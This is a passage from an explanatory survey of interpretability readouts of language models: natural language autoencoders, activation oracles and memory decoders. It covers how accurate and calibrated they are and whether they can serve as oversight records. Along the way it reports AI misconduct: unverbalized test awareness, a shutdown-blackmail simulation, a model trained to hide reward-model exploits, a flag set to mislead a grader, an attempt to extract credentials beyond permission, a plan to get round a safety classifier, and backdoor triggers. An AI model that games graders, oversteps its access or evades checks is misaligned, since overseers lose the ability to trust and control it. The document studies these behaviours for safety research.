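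Most false claims are still related to the text. One description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real court chronicle, when the text was about Korean historical records but didn't name that one. A different NLA described a text that gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but it offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names were wrong, though they kept something of the surname's ending.

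A forum post, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, suggests why such names persist through training. In an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations had no support in the text. Yet replacing every one with another of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and styles lowered it by only 0.072. Apparently, a wrong name can still point the reconstructor towards the right subject, and an arbitrary replacement loses that information. The post covers only one model. Its test also replaced all these details at once, which may be why the effect is much larger than in the tests that changed a single claim.

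### Repetition across positions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final description appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This makes sense if information that the target model retains is present at several neighbouring positions, while the verbalizer invents a different detail each time the activation doesn't supply one.

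A detail repeated in ten descriptions is weaker evidence than the same detail from ten independent sources, because the same verbalizer writes all ten descriptions. The decoder that placed Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan would probably have done so at every position where it could read his name.

### Whether training makes false claims rarer

In Anthropic's NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat over training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it might have been expected to fall, because deleting true claims hurts the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. They take the flat rate as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't reward confabulation directly. The false claims may instead come from the warm start, since only 21% of claims in Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA were true before reinforcement learning began.

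Lek, Xia and colleagues report less reassuring results in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They first tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. In one test, a language model checked each claim in the NLAs' descriptions against the source text. In another, a language model saw only the description and had to choose the true continuation of the text from ten options.

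| Target model | Claims the text contradicted or didn't support | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

A description can evidently be mostly wrong and still identify its text almost every time.

Lek and colleagues then trained new NLAs for three open models. As the FVE rose, false claims became more common and took up more of each description, with increases of up to 11 percentage points. The descriptions also became more informative. To measure this, the researchers used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked who lent the book. They compared the probability of the correct answer given the right description with its probability given the other text's description. The ratio was typically about two or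 three at the start of reinforcement learning, and between three and eleven a few hundred steps later. Anthropic had found a flat rate of false claims. The difference could come from the models, the judges or the way each team counted claims, but the experiments don't show which.

Lek and colleagues blame the reward, which doesn't depend on truth. They also prove that it ignores some true information. For activations of length one, the lowest average loss that a reconstructor can reach from a description *z* is

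2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that could have led to that description. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing north, south, east and west. The description "east or west" rules out half of them. But east and west average to zero, as do all four directions together, so the loss is 2 with or without the description, and the verbalizer gains nothing by writing it.

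Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, the description "east or west" is now useful, because the copy indicates which of the two is more likely. On the three models, 61% to 73% of claims were still unsupported, compared with 78% to 84% for ordinary training, and the descriptions were about as informative. Lek and colleagues don't expect a better reconstruction reward to guarantee true claims.

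### What calibration means

If most specific details are unreliable, a supervisor would want to know which ones to trust. A confidence score is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right. Suppose an oracle answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and another 100 with 30% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated if 80 of the first group and 30 of the second are correct. If only 60 of the first group are correct, the oracle is overconfident by 20 percentage points on that group.

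The expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|.

In the overconfident case, the error is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. An oracle that is right 40% of the time could get an error of zero by attaching "40%" to every answer, but that score would not help anyone choose between answers. The AUC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, here as the probability that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one.

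### Five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on the Taboo task, two for Qwen models and two for Gemma models. For each pairing of method and oracle, they collected 6,000 samples, one for every combination of 20 secret words, 100 prompts to the target model and three questions to the oracle. The table gives the range over the four oracles.

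| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Scores for the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

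Asking the oracles to state their confidence as a number didn't help identify wrong answers. One Gemma oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the larger Qwen oracle reported higher confidence on average when it was wrong. The researchers recovered some information about whether answers were right by asking the same question but measuring the probabilities of five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high", instead of letting the oracle write a response.

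Scoring a list of candidates worked best on every oracle, for both accuracy and confidence, because it excludes generic words that can be more probable than the right answer. Suppose an oracle gives "secret", which is not a candidate, a probability of 0.50, "moon" 0.15 and the other nineteen candidates 0.05 in total. It would answer "secret" in free text, but "moon" has 0.15 / 0.20 = 75% of the probability among the candidates. In the experiment, at least 98% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the twenty candidates, and scoring the candidates recovered the right word in 32% to 48% of those cases. When the researchers kept only the more confident half of the answers, at least nine in ten were correct.

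The method requires a list that includes the true answer, as this list always did. If the supervisor offers $2,400 and $4,800 as the possible refunds and both are wrong, the two scores will still add up to 100%.

When the possible answers couldn't be listed, agreement among twenty samples was the most dependable measure of confidence. If fifteen of the twenty answers are "blue", the confidence is 75%. Ten samples gave most of the benefit of twenty. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, has to suit the oracle, because more randomness means less agreement. Five secret words with known answers were enough for the researchers to find the temperature at which average agreement on those words matched accuracy. Without known answers, a temperature of 1.0 was a safe default.

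With more labelled examples, the probability of a single answer does about as well with a twentieth of the computation for generating answers, once a simple formula rescales it to match past accuracy. On the smaller Qwen oracle, rescaling cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.02 when the examples were a random half of all the samples. But when the examples came from ten of the words and the test used the other ten, the error only fell from 0.17 to 0.13. Some words were about ten times easier to recover than others, so a correction fitted to one set of words worked less well on the other. An auditor looking for an unknown secret is in this harder situation, and Torrielli and colleagues suggest using the scores to decide which answers to check first, rather than reading them as probabilities.

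Agreement between samples can also be used to filter answers. On their own version of the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed on it. Accuracy rose from 46.6% on all cases to 94.3% on the kept answers, but the filter kept only 19.4% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, it would keep about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard about 280 right answers.

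These results may overstate how well the methods work. Most wrong answers in the experiments by Torrielli and colleagues were either blank or words such as "secret" and "password", which a person would discard without a score. The task is a weaker test of whether the methods can tell a correct refund of 4,200 dollars from a plausible but wrong 2,400. Agreement measures how consistent a decoder is, so a strongly biased decoder can score highly even when its answer is wrong.

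### Rewarding true claims

Instead of filtering out false claims afterwards, Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs to make fewer of them. After 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, they ran 50 more with an extra reward. Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text, four sampled continuations of it and a batch of descriptions, and gave each description a score *s* from 1 to 9. The training then added

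0.0213 × (s − 5) / 4

to the reconstruction reward, so a 9 earned a bonus of 0.0213 and a 1 cost as much. Claims about the text had to match the text, and claims about what would come next had to match the continuations. This substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text. The only clear loss was that the NLAs became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. That may be a direct side effect, because an injected concept is in the activation but not in the text, and the reward teaches the verbalizer to stay close to the text.

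Bazzani and Mossing first tried penalising false claims throughout training. This reduced errors in the descriptions, but mainly by making them vague. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA's description confidently included UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The description from the NLA with constant supervision referred to an academic event in a "likely university setting". With the short final phase of supervision, vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale.

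The scoring rules gave almost no credit for vague statements, so it may seem odd that they encouraged them. But errors cost heavily. If a correct name earns *g*, a wrong one costs *c* and the verbalizer is right with probability *p*, naming someone pays only when

p × g > (1 − p) × c.

Anthropic's NLA is 28% accurate on entities. At that accuracy, the verbalizer does better to leave a name out unless *g* is more than two and a half times *c*. "A university" is also the right thing to write if the activation doesn't encode which university it was, and the vaguer wording does harm only when the activation did contain the name.

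String matching is a check that takes less compute. The forum post on Qwen3.6-27B describes adding a reward for the share of names and numbers in a description that also occur in the source text. Over 800 steps, that share rose from 0.12 to 0.42, while the FVE stayed at about 0.41 to 0.42. But this reward doesn't measure whether the verbalizer has put a name in the right place. "The client asked us to phone before the audit on 3 May" would earn the full reward, because its only specific detail, the date, occurs in the source.

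Both rewards depend on the source text, so they can only reward claims that can be checked against it. Opus was instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the target model's inner state, because it could not check them. But a description made up mostly of such claims would still get the lowest score, and the 150-token limit gives the verbalizer some incentive to replace them with claims that earn credit. The experiments also don't show whether a verbalizer that has learned to be accurate about the text is more accurate about the model. Lek and colleagues avoided this kind of supervision because it could draw descriptions away from what the activations reveal.

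### Amounts, dates and names in memory

People usually open a record to find specific details. A supervisor, for example, may already know that a note is about a client's refund, and want to know how much it was, when the client approved it and whether anyone may phone. These details are the claims most often wrong in NLA descriptions, and a missing "not" is especially easy to overlook.

The NLA error rates don't apply to memory decoders. An NLA describes one activation, while a memory decoder like NextMem's learns to reproduce the wording of a passage and does far better on short passages. But its mistakes were also in specifics, such as the city and the pet in the paragraph about Alice.

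Repetition across positions is probably the least useful of the signals above for memory. In NextMem, each vector depends mostly on its own part of the passage, so there may be no neighbouring vector to check the refund amount against. Repeated sampling should still be possible. The supervisor could check the phone call by scoring "phone" against "don't phone". The refund amount has no short list of alternatives to score, so the supervisor would have to decode the note twenty times and count how often each amount appears.

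Unlike an auditor of activations, the firm has every note before compressing it. It could keep the text of a few hundred notes, decode their memory tokens and measure how often an amount with 85% agreement is correct. But most of those notes would contain ordinary amounts, so the correction might not work for unusual ones, just as it didn't transfer well between secret words. The decoder could also return the client's usual $2,400 twenty times out of twenty from memory tokens that have lost the figure. Agreement on $4,200 would be better evidence, because the decoder is unlikely to produce that number unless it came from the memory.

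## Readouts of what a model believes, plans and acts on

If a readout gives a refund amount, an overseer who still has the source text can check the amount against it. A process claim, such as "The agent intends to phone the client", is harder to check because no text records what the agent intends. Even the developers who trained the agent can't look up the right answer.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They edit a readout, make the matching change to the model and see whether its behaviour changes. They change the model's situation and see whether the readouts change as expected. Or they train a model to have a known motive and see whether readouts reveal it. The experiments below all used activations from running models, not stored memory tokens.

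### Editing a readout and steering the model

In the rabbit-to-mouse experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 plans its rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had chosen its rhyme before starting the second line.

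The researchers rewrote the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". If Δ is the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the two versions, the change to the model's activation h is

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. The researchers made this change only at the line break, and only at the layer that the NLA reads. Using the difference should also cancel most of the reconstructor's errors, since both vectors contain nearly the same ones.

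With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had found the planning. On Opus 4.6, the plan may have its main effect at another layer or extend over several tokens, or the reconstructor may have lost part of it, so a failed edit is weak evidence that a readout is wrong.

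A successful edit can also be misleading. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may have made the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not the model had a plan.

Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the end of that line, and steered the model with the average difference from five descriptions. It then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit introduced no number for the model to repeat, so it probably changed how the model treated the reward.

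This result is fragile. Small changes to the prompt, the reward size or the numerical details of the computation affected whether Opus 4.6 chose even numbers in the first place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

A random vector is also an easy control to beat. A vector made by editing the description of some other activation is a stricter one. In one set of maths problems, removing an apparent mistake from the description of a Gemma-3-27B activation, and steering with the difference, corrected the model's answer in 11 of 65 cases. Vectors made from a different problem's description corrected 10 of 65. The content of the edit apparently mattered little, and almost any disturbance of that size could change the model's answer.

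The accounting firm could run a similar test on stored memory without a reconstructor, because its memory system already has an encoder that turns text into memory tokens. The firm would encode the refund note with and without the request not to phone, give each version to a separate copy of the agent, and compare what the two copies do.

### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Some models mention in their written reasoning that they suspect a test, but a model could also suspect one without writing it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for this unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6.

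The researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and described the activation at each one. A language model then graded the descriptions, and a transcript was counted as showing awareness of being tested if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test or benchmark. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

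Under this rule, small error rates add up. If 1% of descriptions mentioned a test for no good reason, and the errors were independent, about 39% of transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would count as aware. The results therefore need to be compared with the rate on ordinary use, which was low. Two of 50 internal coding transcripts counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic puts the rate at under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

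The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. Some descriptions named SWE-bench, but a verbalizer could produce the name through text inversion, by recovering the style of the problem from the activation and then recognising the benchmark on its own. In that case, Opus 4.6 may have treated the problem as ordinary work.

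The researchers also steered the model by adding or subtracting a vector, which they computed as the difference between its activations for a prompt about being tested and for a matching control prompt. Adding the vector raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. The prompts stayed the same, so different test questions can't explain the change. However, the vector went into every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have detected the vector itself rather than a conclusion the model drew from it.

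Finally, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, an exam question about a chemical spectrum became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise. Text inversion could again explain some of the decrease, because the text changed. But it can't easily explain the steering result, so the NLA probably picks up something about evaluation awareness.

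The blackmail test shows how much the measure can miss. In this simulation, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. One NLA description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model's written reasoning in that transcript never mentioned a test. But across all the blackmail transcripts, the NLA descriptions showed awareness of being tested less often than the model's writing did. The descriptions covered only fifty tokens of a response with several thousand, but even those for tokens next to a written suspicion didn't mention it.

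Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is not calibrated, so a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using it only to compare conditions. They also consider asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, but this requires an honest answer, and the question may lead the model to notice clues it had missed.

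### A model that signals its suspicion

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides partial ground truth for whether a model believes it is being tested. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training removed most talk of tests from the model's written reasoning but kept the symbol. The § therefore provides labels for individual conversations, which the comparisons on Opus 4.6 lacked.

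Whether the symbol appears depends on the context in the prompt as well as the format of the question. When the system prompt identified the model as a member of the invented family, § appeared in 99.7% of its answers to a set of exam questions. Adding that this was not an evaluation cut the rate to 0.1%. On a set of harmful requests, the rate rose from 5.0% to 94.3% with a statement in the prompt that this was an evaluation.

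The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations. They built every tool on the original Qwen model, so none had learned what § meant. The table gives the AUC for the best version of each tool. The Jacobian Lens converts an activation into scores for words in the vocabulary.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
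| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

None of the tools is reliable across the four datasets. The BBH scores are also hard to interpret, because the first word of the prompt alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.97. The oracle's median of 0.63 comes from the best of 18 ways of asking and reading the question. A copy of the model without oracle training reached 0.58 under the same selection, so the training added little.

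These results may somewhat understate how well the tools work, because the best scores came from activations just before the model began to reason, when it may not yet have recognised the test. But the task was easy in other ways, since the model relied on conspicuous cues such as exam-style answer formats. The researchers did not test an NLA, so the experiment doesn't directly contradict the findings on Opus 4.6. It gives good reason, though, to doubt an oracle's answer about whether a model suspects a test in a particular conversation.

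### An audit with a planted motive

Researchers can grade a readout of a model's motive if they planted the motive themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from earlier research. Its training documents described an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. One supposed bias favoured chocolate in recipes, and another penalised advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

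An auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the common cause, which was that the model had learned that it was exploiting documented errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions that labelled this a known reward model bias.

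At that rate, about six in seven audits still fail. The NLA also didn't help agents find many more of the individual biases. It helped agents that could search all of the training data, but not those that could search only the pretraining documents, because searching those documents for "reward model" turned up the invented study almost at once. An auditor who picked a later layer would have missed the motive, because the NLA for that layer often mentioned specific biases but never reward models.

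The grading may slightly favour the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the rules from earlier work undervalued evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to make it count.

A larger uncertainty is where the winning descriptions came from. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target model, so it had also learned about the invented study. If an activation encoded only "chocolate in a recipe", the verbalizer might have added the rest from its own weights. The clue would help an auditor looking for hidden training either way. But a claim about how the target model wrote the recipe needs more evidence, because the model could know about the study without using that knowledge.

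### Explanations from real audits

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the language of the coming reply long before the reply began, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language. In the Russian case, mentions of Russian appeared before the user's only obvious cue, the word "vodka". The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

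This led them to suspect that some training examples were faulty, with the user's message translated into English but the answer left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. Retraining the model without them would be a stronger test, but finding them is good evidence that the NLA had led them towards the right explanation.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. They found that the earlier answer influenced the output more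 than the tool's result.

The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph supports the account of the calculation, but it doesn't show whether the model had planned to deceive.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether anyone needed an NLA to think of these explanations. They described the behaviour in four of the NLA case studies to two older Claude models, left out the causes, and asked for five hypotheses. The published explanation was among the first three guesses in 60% to 100% of attempts, depending on the case and the model. For the tool result, it was the first guess every time. An NLA may therefore add little to the list of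 possible causes. But an auditor also has to choose which cause to investigate, and the early mentions of Russian gave the researchers a reason to look for one particular fault.

Audits of newer models also used NLAs. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value True. The NLA descriptions mentioned a grader and described the variable as a trick to mislead it, but the model's output contained no such reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing mention that Claude Opus 4.8 similarly appeared, during training, to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output had mentioned.

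In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the auditors expected such readouts to contain false details, but considered a concept well supported if it recurred across several tokens. They also compared the readouts with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into features with short labels.

In one session, a user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched the file system for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Descriptions of its activations included the phrase "a secret exfiltration mechanism" for this attempt, along with the words "longshot" and "risky". Features related to security risks were active at the same time. The auditors concluded that the model represented its actions as unsafe, but found no clear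 evidence that it knew they were wrong.

The tools gave different impressions in another session. After a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, the model planned to work around the block by having the user add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote the plan. The descriptions, taken from the moment of the first block, presented the workaround as legitimate and included the phrase "deferring the flag to the user is the right call".

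Anthropic reconciles the features with the descriptions by suggesting that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. This is plausible, but nobody can verify it against what the model actually believed. A supervisor who had only the features would probably suspect concealment, while one who had only the descriptions would probably see an honest misunderstanding.

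### Predicting what would have happened otherwise

"The agent didn't phone because of the client's request" implies that the agent would have behaved differently without the request. NLAs have done poorly in tests of this kind of claim.

In Bazzani and Mossing's hint test, Qwen3-8B read 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. In 438 cases, the model chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, so the mark had misled it. In another 438, it gave the same wrong answer with and without the mark. A judge had to tell the two groups apart from descriptions of the activation at the last mark. Longer training and the new designs didn't help, probably because the judge would need to know what the model would have answered without the mark.

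Karvonen and colleagues tested the same ability on ordinary conversations. In one, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", which showed that the original names had misled it.

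The researchers collected 1,294 such edits for Gemma, some of which changed its behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and some by no more than 15. A second model predicted from the transcript whether each edit would have a large effect. It could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The table gives the AUC for three predictors.

| Available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
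|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini much worse. More questions, more tokens and better instructions for the predictor didn't help.

The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Weaker hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the transcript. The descriptions also made Opus 4.8 predict too often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits with no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour.

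One case shows how a reasonable description can suggest the wrong cause. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. When given only the transcript, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer because the name appeared only in that setting.

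These results are consistent with the successes on planted motives. Training a model to have a secret or a hidden motive often leaves unusual content in its activations that an auditor can notice, such as the word "moon" in a conversation that never mentions it. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of the model's behavior is usually already in the prompt, along with many other possible causes.

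Karvonen and colleagues allowed the predictors only to read activations, because editing the prompt would have revealed the answer. In practice, an overseer who can edit the prompt and rerun the model should do so. If the firm wants to know whether the client's request stopped the agent from phoning, it can remove the request and run the agent again. Readouts would be most useful when such an experiment is impossible, but the firm would then have no way to check them.

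### Reasoning without written steps

A model that has to answer immediately does all its reasoning in its activations, so a readout might be the only way to follow that reasoning. Results on open NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B are mostly discouraging. Each model correctly answered 45 of 123 easy competition maths problems. The table shows what graders found in descriptions of the last activation before the answer.

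| Content of the description | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a hint of relevant reasoning | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| A reasonably coherent line of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

In one of the best examples, the problem was to find the slope of a line through two points. The description included the right formula, an intermediate value of 14/7 and the final answer of 2. Even this description might not report what Gemma did. A verbalizer that recovered the problem and the likely answer could fill in the steps itself. This would be easier when the answer is right, which is also when the descriptions look best.

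The reconstruction score doesn't rule out this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions from the problem statements alone. The best of ten imitations rebuilt the activation about as well as the NLA's real description, although a single imitation usually did worse. The same doubt applies more strongly to an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B. Given activations from the whole problem, it produced convincing solutions that led to the right answer, and did so about as often when Qwen's own answer was badly wrong.

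The models may also have done little reasoning for a description to report, since most of their wrong answers could have been guesses. That would explain many of the NLAs' failures, but it wouldn't help an overseer who has to decide whether a fluent account of the steps is true.

### What a model may be unable to put into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in an activation can't be put into words. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A model may respond to the trigger without being able to name it, even though other methods can detect the trigger in its activations. A verbalizer starts as a copy of that model, so it could have the same limitation.

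The FVE doesn't show when this happens. The Claude NLAs leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Some of that variance may be detail that a longer description could include, and some may be impossible to describe well in words, but the FVE doesn't separate the two.

A further difficulty with process claims is that the process may not be present in any single activation. An activation can encode 491 without encoding how the model calculated it. The calculation depends on the model's weights and on many activations at different layers and positions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs can't currently describe how these combine. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding causes may require access to the weights or to the connections between features, but they don't rule out that the activations contain the causes and that better tools could extract them.

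Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that unverbalizable information doesn't appear to have hindered their audits so far, but an auditor who relied on readouts would have trouble noticing if it had. If someone trained the accounts agent to ignore clients' requests whenever an invoice number ends in 7, the descriptions might accurately mention the invoice and the request every time without ever mentioning the 7. The firm could find the rule by varying the invoice numbers and watching when the agent phones, but the readouts would give it no reason to start with the invoice numbers.

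## Whether a readout can serve as an oversight record

How much a readout's errors matter depends on what an auditor does with it. A readout that is often wrong can still be useful if someone checks it before acting, but it is much less useful if the firm files it as the official account of what its agent knew.

When descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned Russian surprisingly early in a conversation, the researchers treated this as a lead to investigate and later found faulty examples in the training data. Those examples are now the main evidence, and if the lead had been wrong, the researchers would have lost some time.

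A readout corroborates a claim when it supports something the auditor already has reason to believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an NLA to investigate "answer thrashing", in which Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that an answer was 24 but kept writing 48. They already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers, so descriptions that mentioned a memorised answer would have supported that explanation. Corroboration is strongest when the two sources are unlikely to share a mistake. They found that sparse autoencoder features generally agreed with NLA descriptions, but the features tend to be broader than the claims in the descriptions, so a feature for Korean history would agree with a description that named the wrong king.

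A record is an account that people rely on without redoing the work. If a client disputes a refund two years later, the firm will open the file, read "4,200 dollars" and consider the matter settled. By then the firm may have replaced the agent, so nobody could rerun it to check the figure.

### What a record needs

An oversight record should cover what matters, be accurate on each item, and identify its source and time. Repeating the reading should give the same result. The record should also be independent of the system it describes and practical to produce routinely. The table gives a judgement on each point, assuming the operator has saved the vectors and the decoder.

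| | Decoded memory text | Soft prompt description | Oracle answer | NLA description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Good for short passages | The intended task only | Only what someone asks | Partial |
| Accuracy of each item | High for short passages, lower for long ones | Mixed | Low for open questions | Low for names and numbers |
| Source and time | Traceable with a good log | Traceable to a training run | Traceable to an activation | Traceable to an activation |
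| Same result on repetition | Likely if the memory is intact | Uncertain | Depends on the wording | Wording varies each time |
| Independence | Moderate | Tends to repeat the official task | Influenced by the question | Better than asking the model |
| Cost | Low | Low after training | Low per question | High |

Decoded memory text comes closest to an oversight record, mainly because its decoder was trained to reproduce a known passage. The other readouts are better suited to finding leads and sometimes to corroborating other evidence.

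### Coverage

A decoder like NextMem's returns nearly all the words of a short note. But the note may have changed in memory since the agent first stored it. Many systems merge older items to save space, and Gou warns that this can lose details and the conditions attached to them. "Don't phone before the audit" might become "don't phone". The decoder can then return only the merged version, and the firm would wrongly conclude that the client never wanted another call.

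A soft prompt description covers the official task but may omit the shortcut the vectors use. An oracle answers only the questions someone thinks to ask. An NLA needs no question, but each description is limited to fewer than 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs on activations from longer texts. The verbalizer therefore couldn't copy out the whole text even if training rewarded copying.

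These gaps matter because people also use records to show that something did *not* happen. A complete call log with no call to the client on 4 May shows that the agent didn't phone the client that day, but the agent may have been about to phone even if a description of its activation doesn't mention it.

A readout can also be true and contain almost no information. Denamganaï, in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measures the informativeness of a statement *c* as

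I(c) = −log μ(c),

where μ(c) is the share of activations for which the statement is true. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so μ is 1 and the informativeness is 0. A statement that is true of one activation in a thousand scores about 6.9. An operator who checked only for truth could end up with a flawless record made of statements like the one about processing text.

### Accuracy item by item

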